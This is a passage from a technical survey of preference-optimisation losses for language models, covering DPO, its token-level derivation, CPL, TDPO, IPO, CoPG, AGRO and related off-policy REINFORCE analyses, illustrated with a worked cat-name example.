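$$-\beta\,d(y_1,y_2)\,\big[p^*-\sigma(\beta m_\theta)\big]\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

where $m_\theta$ is now the log-ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The model that wrote the responses affects only $d$. If the policy predicts every preference correctly, all the brackets are zero, and the total is zero whatever the values of $d$. Importance weights would rescale $d$, and rescaling zeros leaves them at zero.

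REINFORCE lacks this property because its terms $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ are generally not zero at the best policy. With the KL term included, they average to zero only when the responses are sampled from the policy itself. Changing the mix of samples therefore moves the solution, as in the three-response example.

Rearranging the formula for the reward gives the condition that DPO exploits. At the optimum, for every response that the reference policy can produce,

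$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for all responses to the prompt. The converse is also true. Any policy that meets the condition must equal $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-c)/\beta}$, and since its probabilities sum to one, $c$ must equal $\beta\log Z$ and the policy must be $\pi^*$. Comparing two responses removes the unknown constant, which makes pairs a natural way to check the condition.

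| Response | Left-hand side, current policy | Left-hand side, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Try Misty | 0.144 | 0.235 |
| Try Ash | 0.144 | 0.235 |
| Maybe Pepper | 0.438 | 0.235 |

The current policy passes the test for Misty and Ash, which is why the gradient on that pair vanished. It fails for Pepper, giving it a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.375. More labels on Misty and Ash would never reveal this error, but labels comparing Misty with Pepper would, because the current policy implies that 73% of judges prefer Misty when the true figure is 67%.

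The data must therefore include every response that the reference can produce in some comparison, and chains of comparisons must connect all these responses. No real language dataset comes close to this coverage, so in practice DPO relies on the model to generalise from the responses in the data to the rest.

The policy class must also contain the optimum, so that some setting of the parameters reproduces $\pi^*$. Suppose a crude model has to give Misty and Pepper the same log-ratio, and therefore the same margin over Ash. Judges prefer Misty to Ash 67% of the time and Pepper to Ash 50% of the time. If 90% of the pairs compare Misty with Ash and 10% compare Pepper with Ash, the best fit predicts 65% for both. With the proportions reversed, it predicts 52%. The errors can no longer all be zero, so the source of the data determines which errors are small and which are large.

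Finally, the labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the reward that the policy is supposed to maximise. If labellers accidentally click the wrong response 10% of the time, the 67% preference for Misty becomes 63% in the data, and the inferred reward gap shrinks from 0.693 to 0.547. If preferences form a cycle, no policy can match them all, and the fit again depends on how often each pair appears.

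Rafailov and colleagues trained on other models' responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, the human preferences compared samples from a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. In a direct comparison, human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. For dialogue, an unknown language model had written the pairs, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method in the study that improved on the chosen responses. These results, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, show that old pairs can work well, but the study had no matching run on fresh pairs to measure the effect of the mismatch.

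### The same loss from single tokens

The derivation so far treats the response as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that treating each token as an action leads to the same loss. The idea is to apply the closed-form solution to the choice of the last token, compute the value of that choice, and work backwards.

In the cat example, the reference policy begins with "Try" 40% of the time and then picks Misty or Ash with equal probability. We assign the whole reward for Misty to that word. After "Try", only the choice of name remains, so the best achievable value is $\beta$ times the log of the normalising constant for that choice, which is 0.5 × log(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.458. The value after "Maybe" is 0. At the prompt, each first word is worth its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to, so the same formula gives 0.5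 × log(0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.235, which is the $\beta\log Z(x)$ found earlier.

In general, with a value of zero once the response has ended,

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1}),\qquad V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}$$

This is a soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation would set the value of a state to that of its best action, whereas the soft version takes all actions into account and approaches the ordinary one as $\beta$ shrinks. (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues include $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in $Q^*$, which gives the same policy.) The optimal choice of token is

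$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,e^{A^*(s_t,a_t)/\beta},\qquad A^*(s_t,a_t)=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)$$

where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage. It raises the probability of "Try" from 0.4 to 0.625 and that of "Misty" after "Try" from 0.5 to 0.8. The product is 0.5, the response-level answer.

Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q^*$ gives the reward in terms of the policy, one token at a time:

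$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

Adding this up over a response, the value after each token appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, and only the value of the prompt survives:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(x)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

For "Try Misty", the right-hand side is 0.235 + 0.223 + 0.235 = 0.693. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response, which leaves the DPO loss. DPO can therefore represent any token-level reward up to the reshuffling by a function $\Phi$ described in the previous section, with $V^*$ as $\Phi$.

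The telescoping depends on deterministic transitions. If the next state were random, $Q^*$ would contain the average value of the possible next states, while the sum over an actual trajectory would contain the value of the state that occurred. This random difference doesn't cancel between two trajectories. Suppose an assistant sends a query to a search tool that returns a useful page half the time, and that the value is 1 with the page and 0 without it. Two runs with the same query can then differ by 1 in total reward although no token caused the difference. DPO would attribute the better outcome to the text of the run that got the page.

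Ordinary text generation avoids this problem because its transitions are deterministic. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest extending DPO to web-browsing agents and multi-turn conversations. The derivation still holds if the environment always responds to an action in the same way, but not if the same action can lead to different pages or user replies.

### What the token-level view predicts

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested three consequences of this derivation, using Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and the Reddit summaries.

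If the log-ratio of each token estimates its advantage, DPO should be able to locate an error even though the labels apply to whole responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards were low on the altered words and similar elsewhere. The paper includes two more examples of this kind and calls the evidence qualitative. The examples are encouraging, but three hand-picked posts cannot establish how reliably DPO assigns credit.

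Many systems search for good continuations using a separately trained value function. The token equation also implies that, for an optimal policy, the reward so far plus the reference term and the value of the next state equals a constant plus $\beta$ times the log-probability of the text. Searching for high value therefore amounts to searching for probable text, which beam search does by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step. With five beams, the win rate against the preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15% on 256 held-out prompts, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which the paper attributes to over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward.

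The derivation also bears on a puzzling observation, that the probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO training. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference's responses, whereas the penalty in the objective is the reverse KL divergence. The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policies differ. Developers often create the reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If the reference reproduces their distribution, the average log-ratio of the chosen responses must fall. In the experiment, this average fell when fine-tuning preceded DPO, while the margin over the rejected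 responses grew. Without fine-tuning, the average showed little trend, and the implicit rewards of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

The argument makes a fall in probability unsurprising, but the fall could still be harmful. The identity holds for any policy that differs from the reference, good or bad, and does not show which responses gain the lost probability. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that DPO may shift probability from all the responses in the data to extrapolated responses outside it.

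### When labels reflect regret

Both derivations of DPO assume that judges compare total rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that judges compare regret, which is how far each behaviour falls short of the best one. Regret equals the sum of optimal advantages with the sign reversed.

The summed-reward and regret models make different predictions about a robot that receives a reward only when it reaches a goal. The robot moves towards the goal in one clip and away from it in another, but doesn't reach it in either. Both clips have a total reward of zero, so the summed-reward model predicts that judges are equally likely to prefer either one. If moving away adds 1 to the regret, the regret model predicts that 73% of judges prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal.

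*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed the regret model. On a dataset of human preferences, this model described people's choices better than a model based on summed rewards, and it led to better-aligned policies. However, according to Hejna and colleagues, earlier algorithms based on the regret model had been tested only in simple grid worlds.

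For Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), the regret assumption shortens the derivation. Hejna and colleagues use an objective that rewards randomness in the policy, equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The optimal advantage is then $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$. Substituting it into the preference model gives a loss on two behaviour segments $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$, the first of which the judge preferred:

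$$\mathcal L_{\text{CPL}}=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{\xi^+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\xi^-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$ discounts later steps. A non-uniform reference policy turns the log-probabilities into log-ratios. No value function appears, so no terms have to telescope or cancel. The segments can start in different states and stop midway, and the transitions can be random. In the search example, a judge who judges by regret would not penalise the assistant for bad luck. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited regret-based preferences.

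The reward and regret assumptions are equivalent if transitions are deterministic, rewards are not discounted, and both segments start in the same state and run to the end. Complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions, which is why Zeng and colleagues could replace rewards with advantages, as described in the previous section. Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as the special case of CPL in which each segment is one action from a shared state. The choice between reward and regret therefore makes no difference to the loss for standard preference pairs. It would matter for unfinished responses, or for conversations in which the user's replies vary.

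The CPL experiments used six simulated robot manipulation tasks, with data from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline was P-IQL, which learns a reward and then applies offline reinforcement learning. With one comparison per segment, CPL did better than P-IQL on five of the six tasks when the robot observed the state directly, and the two performed similarly on most tasks when it used camera images. With images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million. The labels were synthetic and followed an estimate of regret, so the experiments did not test CPL's central assumption that preferences follow regret.

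Results with 100 or 500 real human labels were mixed. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one dataset of a simulated hopping robot, but 48 against P-IQL's 72 on one of a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels didn't reflect regret, because a single person had produced them by following planned rules. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL and repeats the criticism that summed rewards describe human preferences poorly.

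### Changing the penalty for each token

Zeng and colleagues' token-level DPO (TDPO) also assumes summed token rewards, but it arrives at a different loss because it optimises the next token at each state assuming the reference policy will write the rest. In the cat example, this undervalues the chance to pick Misty after "Try", so the probability of "Try" rises to 0.571 instead of 0.625.

The normalising constant now depends on the text so far and differs between the two responses. Zeng and colleagues remove it by subtracting the reference policy's average from each token's score. The average log-ratio under the reference is a negative forward KL divergence, so the subtraction adds such a divergence at every token. The preference model becomes

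$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta m_\theta+\beta D(y_1)-\beta D(y_2)\Big),\qquad D(y)=\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

where $m_\theta$ is the log-ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, and the states in $D(y)$ are the prefixes of $y$. In practice, Zeng and colleagues prefer a second version, which scales the added terms by a constant and blocks the gradient through the chosen response's divergence. That version no longer follows from the derivation, but it performed better. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it reached 67% accuracy relative to the chosen responses, against 59% for DPO, and its responses were more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 against 3.2.

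*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the log-ratios but lets the strength of the penalty vary by token. It replaces $\beta$ with $\beta f(\hat r(s_t,a_t))$, where $\hat r$ is an existing estimate of the token's reward and $f$ is a positive function, so how far a token can deviate from the reference depends on its estimated reward. The estimate can come from the token log-ratios of a model already trained with DPO. Because each token has its own factor, the values no longer telescope, so Zhu and colleagues use a separate theorem to eliminate the normalising constants. On three instruction-following benchmarks, they report gains over the best competing method of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

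TDPO and TGDPO make their token-level problems solvable by drawing partial responses from the dataset instead of the trained policy, which would produce different ones. DPO's token-level derivation doesn't need this substitution because it solves for the whole sequence of choices at once.

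## Pairwise losses as policy gradients without importance weights

DPO derives a valid loss from the KL-penalised objective by expressing the reward in terms of the policy. A second derivation from the same objective justifies an update that looks almost exactly like REINFORCE on old responses, without importance weights. It works with any numerical reward and any number of responses per prompt. For two responses and a preference label, it produces the loss of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

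### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

Most versions of REINFORCE subtract a baseline from the reward, a number that is the same for every response to a prompt. Cao and colleagues study all updates of the form

$$g(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\omega_\pi(x,y)\,\big(R_\pi(x,y)-b_\pi(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, $\omega_\pi$ is a weight on each response and $b_\pi$ is the baseline. Without a KL penalty, $R_\pi$ is the reward. With one, it is the penalised return:

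$$R_\pi(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Setting $\omega_\pi=\pi/\mu$ gives ordinary importance sampling, and setting it to 1 leaves the old data uncorrected.

Cao and colleagues ask when the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is a stationary point, meaning that the update is zero there. An update that fails this test will move a model away from the right answer even if training starts at it. Their Proposition 1 shows that, with a KL penalty, at least one of two conditions must hold at $\pi^*$:

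- the weights are proportional to $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, the importance weights of whole responses;
- the baseline equals the optimal soft value $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$.

The proof follows one quantity through the response. For each response, multiply its frequency in the old data by its weight and its advantage (return minus baseline):

$$M(y)=\mu(y\mid x)\,\omega_\pi(x,y)\,\big(R_\pi(x,y)-b_\pi(x)\big)$$

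We call this the response's pull, $M(y)$, which can be negative. At a stationary point, the total pull at any partial response must divide among the possible next tokens in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Otherwise, the update would make a token with more than its share more probable. Multiplying these proportions from the first token to the last gives $M(y)=m(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$, where $m(x)$ is the total pull for the prompt.

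As the previous section showed, with a KL penalty the penalised return at $\pi^*$ is $V^*(x)$ for every response, so the advantage is always $V^*(x)-b(x)$. If this is zero, every response contributes zero to the gradient, whatever its weight. Otherwise, dividing by it leaves weights proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$.

In the cat-name example, a wrong baseline pulls even the optimal policy towards the older model. At the optimal policy (0.5 for Misty, 0.125 for Ash and 0.375 for Pepper), every penalised return is 0.235. Suppose the data comes from the older model (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), all importance weights are 1 and there is no baseline. With one adjustable score per response, each score's update is the older model's probability minus the policy's, multiplied by 0.235. The updates are −0.071, +0.041 and +0.029. Subtracting a baseline of 0.235 from the returns makes all three zero.

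On-policy, the baseline only reduces noise. It does not change the average update, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. With old data, the baseline helps determine which policy training converges to.

Without a KL penalty, Proposition 1 leaves importance weights as the only option, but this depends on Cao and colleagues' definition, which rules out an update that merely keeps pushing towards the highest-reward response. Such an update would do no harm when nothing penalises leaving the reference. For example, unweighted REINFORCE with the average reward of the old data as its baseline changes each response's score at the constant rate $\mu(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, and the response with the highest rate eventually takes all the probability. In the three-response example from the first section, C has a reward of 6 and makes up 10% of the old data. Its rate is 0.42,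 against 0.06 for B, so training converges on C, the best response, without weights or a penalty.

That success depends on the data. If C made up 1% of the old responses and B 39%, the rates would be 0.05 for C and 0.22 for B, and the policy would end up always giving B, whose reward is 2. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-action problem of this kind to show that plain REINFORCE can settle on a suboptimal policy.

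Cao and colleagues call an update consistent if $\pi^*$ is a stationary point. This is a weaker condition than unbiasedness, which requires the update to equal the true gradient at every policy. At the current policy from the previous section (0.60, 0.15, 0.25), the true gradient for the scores of Misty, Ash and Pepper is −0.044, −0.011 and +0.055. The unweighted update on the older model's responses, with their average penalised return as the baseline, is −0.029, −0.044 and +0.073. Both raise Pepper and lower the other two, but the unweighted update puts more of the reduction on Ash because the older model wrote Ash more often than it wrote Misty.

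A consistent update can therefore take a different path to the optimum, and being stationary at $\pi^*$ doesn't guarantee that training will get there. But the method avoids whole-response importance weights, whose variance typically grows exponentially with response length.

### Subtracting the mean minimises a variance

Using the average penalised return of the old responses as the baseline meets the second condition without computing $V^*(x)$, which is as hard to compute as $Z(x)$. This works because every response has a penalised return of $V^*(x)$ at the optimal policy, so the average over any set of responses is also $V^*(x)$.

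This choice also turns the update into the gradient of a simple loss. Take the variance of the penalised return over the old responses to a prompt. Only the log-ratio depends on the parameters, so $\nabla R_\pi=-\beta\nabla\log\pi$, and

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu}(R_\pi)=2\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R_\pi-\mathbb E_\mu R_\pi)\,\nabla R_\pi\big]=-2\beta\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[(R_\pi-\mathbb E_\mu R_\pi)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

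Apart from the factor $2\beta$, a gradient descent step on the variance is the same as the unweighted update with the mean subtracted. Training pushes all the penalised returns towards the same value. In the cat example, the variance of the penalised returns over the older model's responses is 0.022 under the current policy and zero under the optimal one.

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) introduced this variance as a loss for language models in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. They prove that the optimal policy is the loss's only global minimum if the behaviour policy and the candidate policies can produce exactly the same responses as the reference. When each response has its own score, the update for that score is $\mu(y)\,(R_\pi(y)-\mathbb E_\mu R_\pi)$, which is zero for every response only if all the returns are equal. This may not hold for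 a neural network, because it shares parameters between responses.

Estimating the variance requires at least two responses to each prompt. When there is only one, Tang and colleagues point to an earlier method that trains a second function $V(x)$ alongside the policy and minimises $\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\big)^2$. For a fixed policy, the best $V(x)$ is the mean of the other terms, which makes the average squared error equal to the variance. With a group of responses, this mean can be computed directly, without training a second function.

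Cao and colleagues show that the same minimum solves a problem from value-based reinforcement learning, which learns the values of actions and derives a policy from those values. The errors in the soft Bellman equation sum to $V(x)-R_\pi(x,y)$ over a response, where $V(x)$ is the learned function's value for the prompt. Minimising the average square of this sum selects the same policies as minimising the variance, provided the learned function can freely shift its value for each prompt. Like DPO's token-level derivation, this relies on deterministic transitions.

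The KL penalty has to be calculated on the same old responses as the reward. Suppose the reward part of the update uses old data, but the penalty part is the exact gradient of the KL divergence, averaged over the current policy. At the optimal policy in the cat example, this update changes Misty's score by −0.062 and Pepper's by +0.061, when both changes should be zero. The error arises because Misty has a weight of 20% in the reward part, as under the older model, but 50% in the penalty part. In a small tabular test with data from the reference policy, Tang and colleagues also found that the combined update did not converge to the optimal policy, whereas minimising the variance did.

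### Two responses and the IPO loss

For two responses, the usual estimate of the variance is $\frac12(R_1-R_2)^2$. Writing out the penalised returns gives

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=\frac12\Big[(r_1-r_2)-\beta m_\theta\Big]^2$$

where $m_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the first response minus that of the second. The loss pulls $\beta m_\theta$ towards the difference in rewards, and its gradient is

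$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=-\beta\big[(r_1-r_2)-\beta m_\theta\big]\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Like the DPO gradient, this gradient pushes the probability of one response up and the other down, but it is weighted by the remaining error in the reward difference.

Preference data contains labels instead of rewards. Suppose each label counts as a reward difference of ½ in favour of the chosen response, and set $\beta=\tau$. Then

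$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=\frac12\Big[\frac12-\tau m_\theta\Big]^2=\frac{\tau^2}{2}\Big[m_\theta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big]^2$$

The loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived for IPO is $\big(m_\theta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$, averaged over the pairs. The two differ only by the constant $\tau^2/2$, so they have the same minimum.

The ½ still needs a justification. In the IPO objective, the reward of a response is its average chance of beating a response from $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the older model, Misty's chance is 63.3% and Ash's is 46.7%, so the reward difference is 0.167. Two thirds of judges prefer Misty, giving a label of +½, and one third prefer Ash, giving −½, so the average label is also 0.167.

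The match is exact for this pair because Ash and Pepper are equally good. With other preferences, individual pairs may not match. In the cyclic preferences described earlier, judges preferred Misty to Ash 67% of the time, yet Misty had the lower chance of beating the older model. These mismatches cancel over the whole dataset if both responses in each pair are independent samples from $\mu$. The margin is one response's log-ratio minus the other's, so only each response's average target over all opponents matters. That average is its chance of winning minus ½, whether the targets are labels or true reward differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues reached the same constant from labels of 1 and 0 by averaging over both orders of each pair.

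Many real datasets break the assumption of independent samples. In the data for Olmo 3, for example, a large model writes every chosen response and a small one writes every rejected response, so the disagreements need not cancel. One can still minimise the loss, but its target need not correspond to a difference in win rates against a common opponent.

IPO and DPO start with the same gradient factor, but their factors then diverge. The table gives the factor multiplying $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ for one labelled pair, with $\beta=\tau=0.5$ and IPO scaled as in $\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}$.

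| Log-ratio margin | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.09 | −0.50 |

With a single label, IPO stops increasing the margin at $1/(2\tau)=1$ and reduces it if it grows larger, while DPO would never stop increasing it. With labels from many judges, IPO stops at a margin of 0.33 for Misty and Ash, compared with 1.39 for DPO. If IPO learned all the pairs equally well, it would give Misty a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.50 for DPO. The difference comes from the reward, because IPO uses a gap of 0.167 in the chance of winning while DPO uses a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.693. The same penalty coefficient therefore has a much stronger effect in IPO.

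### Contrastive Policy Gradient

IPO is limited to preference labels, but the squared loss works with any reward. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) give the example of unit tests for generated code, a useful signal that direct methods such as DPO cannot optimise. Their algorithm, CoPG, learns from scores on whole responses. Tang and colleagues note that the two-response version of their gradient resembles both CoPG and IPO, with a reward difference in place of IPO's preference.

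Flet-Berliac and colleagues describe CoPG as an off-policy policy gradient that needs no importance sampling, and show that it includes both IPO and the classic policy gradient as special cases. They stress the importance of "(the right) state baseline", which is consistent with Proposition 1. They tested CoPG on a toy bandit problem and on summarisation. In the summarisation experiment, a learned reward function served as the ground truth, so the results could show how well CoPG optimises a given reward but not whether people preferred the summaries.

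The language-model company Cohere, where CoPG originated, later used it to train a commercial model. The company's report *Command A* (2025) gives a version for two or more responses from any source. When all the responses are freshly sampled from the current policy, CoPG is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which uses the average reward of the other responses as each response's baseline. Cohere mostly ran CoPG either on fixed datasets or on fresh samples, although the loss also allows a mixture of the two.

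*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from another group, uses CoPG to train against a language model that assigns discrete ratings. The paper gives three reasons for this choice: CoPG accepts arbitrary rewards, needs no separate value model (unlike PPO), and converges faster than DPO and IPO.

CoPG requires several responses to each prompt and uses only their total scores. *ShiQ* (2025) proposes a token-level loss that works with single responses and can use rewards on individual tokens. To learn from partial responses in the same way, CoPG would need pairs of continuations for every shared prefix.

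### Testing the variance loss on mathematics

Tang and colleagues used their method, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), to train Llama 3 8B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short answers. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and any other answer received 0. Each update used four responses per problem. For each response, they subtracted the average penalised return of the other three from its own, which gives an unbiased estimate of the variance gradient.

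The first experiments used fresh samples, for which off-policy AGRO and the ordinary KL-penalised policy gradient should behave identically. Both improved test performance by about 4% over the starting model. On-policy AGRO improved it by 7%, but this is not evidence about learning from old data, because the on-policy gradient also accounts for how changing the policy changes which responses it samples. This adds a term that makes responses with unusual returns less probable.

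It is also unclear why the extra term should help. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a very weak penalty, correct answers are the unusual ones on any problem the model solves less than half the time, so the term alone would discourage them. The curves average only two runs per method.

In the offline experiment, the starting model generated all the responses in a fixed dataset. A policy gradient without a penalty improved at first and then collapsed. The baseline with a penalty used the exact KL divergence at each token of these responses. AGRO reached a higher peak than this baseline and did better after the same number of passes through the data. Tang and colleagues present these results as curves, without summary numbers.

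When Tang and colleagues instead replaced fresh samples with stored ones half the time, AGRO and the penalised policy gradient performed about equally well. The choice of penalty made a visible difference only when the data was much further from the current policy. Training with stored samples improved performance more slowly per step than training on fresh ones, but gained as much reward for a given KL divergence from the reference. They caution that learning can still become unstable when the data is extremely off-policy, and suggest combining the method with importance sampling.

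### REINFORCE as the first step of a pairwise loss

Yao and colleagues reach ordinary REINFORCE from the same squared differences. At each iteration, they take the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference and define a loss over all pairs in a group of $K$ responses:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i<j}\frac{(a_i-a_j)^2}{(1+\tau)^2},\qquad a_i=r_i-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i\mid x)}$$

At the start of the iteration, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$ and every log-ratio is zero. The gradient for each pair then contains only the reward difference $r_i-r_j$. Adding up all the pairs that include response $i$ gives $K(r_i-\bar r)$, so one gradient step changes the parameters in the direction

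$$\frac{2\tau}{(1+\tau)^2}\cdot\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

This update is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline, and its derivation does not require the responses to be sampled from $\pi_t$. The appendix to *Trinity-RFT* (2025), a paper on a software framework for this kind of training, had already reported that such an update can be workable on off-policy data. *REBEL* (2024) also reduces reinforcement learning to a series of squared-loss regressions on relative rewards.

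The match with REINFORCE lasts for only one step. By the second step on the same batch, the log-ratios are no longer zero, so the pairwise loss starts to counteract further movement away from the reference, while plain REINFORCE does not. Resetting the reference at every iteration also changes the policy that training converges to. The exact solution to the penalised problem multiplies the reference policy by $e^{r/\tau}$ and renormalises it. Each reset applies this factor again, until the highest-reward response has nearly all the probability. The penalty therefore limits the size of each step but doesn't keep the model near its original reference.

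Yao and colleagues state that their interpretation does not guarantee convergence on arbitrary data. Following a single gradient from a few responses may not even move the policy towards the current iteration's solution. They conclude that off-policy REINFORCE needs a way to limit each update or a deliberate choice of training data. From experiments with GRPO, they report that clipping contributes much more to its stability than the importance weights do.

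### When the baseline leaves out the penalty

The variance derivation subtracts the mean of the penalised return, which includes the log-ratios. Several recent algorithms subtract a number calculated from the rewards alone. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, work out which policy these algorithms aim for. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be both the behaviour policy and the reference, and let $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Up to a constant that doesn't affect training, the objective is

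$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[(r-b)\log\rho(y)-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\log^2\rho(y)\Big]$$

The gradient of the loss has exactly the form that Cao and colleagues study, with importance weights of 1, a penalised return and a baseline $b$. The policy that optimises the KL-penalised objective is therefore stationary only if $b=V^*(x)$.

For any other baseline, the rule from the proof above identifies the new target. At a stationary point, each response's pull is proportional to its probability. In terms of $\rho$, this becomes

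$$\log\rho(y)+\lambda\,\rho(y)=\frac{r(x,y)-b(x)}{\beta}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If $\lambda$ is zero, the solution is the familiar $\rho=e^{(r-b)/\beta}$. If it is positive, the solution is

$$\rho(y)=\frac1\lambda W\Big(\lambda\,e^{(r(x,y)-b(x))/\beta}\Big)$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)\,e^{W(z)}=z$. For large $z$ it grows only like a logarithm. When $\lambda=1$, the probability ratio of a very good response therefore rises roughly in line with its advantage instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this target pessimistic because it puts less trust in a few high-reward samples.

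$\lambda$ is positive if the baseline $b$ lies below $V^*(x)$ and negative if $b$ lies above it. The table applies this to the cat names, with the older model as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\beta=0.5$.

| Baseline | Value | $\lambda$ | Misty | Ash | Pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal soft value | 0.235 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.312 |
| Mean reward | 0.139 | 0.14 | 0.448 | 0.207 | 0.345 |
| Mean reward minus $\beta$ | −0.361 | 1.03 | 0.318 | 0.256 | 0.426 |

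The older model gave Misty a probability of 0.2. All three targets improve on that value, but those with lower baselines stay closer to it. Sakhi and colleagues recommend the last row, which they prove always gives $\lambda\ge1$.

Sakhi and colleagues mainly compare with OAPL, an algorithm for training reasoning models on responses from out-of-date copies of the policy. OAPL estimates the optimal soft value from a group of $G$ responses as $\beta\log\big(\frac1G\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}\big)$. They prove that, averaged over small groups, this estimate generally makes $\lambda$ negative. The target is then more aggressive than the exponential of the estimated advantages, and small errors in those advantages can change it sharply. They attribute OAPL's success to its implementation, which uses a much larger $\beta$ in the baseline than in the penalty. This moves the baseline towards the mean reward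 and makes $\lambda$ positive again.

"More aggressive" here doesn't necessarily mean more aggressive than the KL-penalised optimum. With groups of four in the cat example, OAPL's estimate gives a target probability of 0.40 for Misty, below the optimum of 0.50. Each response's own reward raises its baseline, so small groups shrink the gap between good and bad responses. Sensitivity to errors is the more serious problem, especially when $\beta$ is small.

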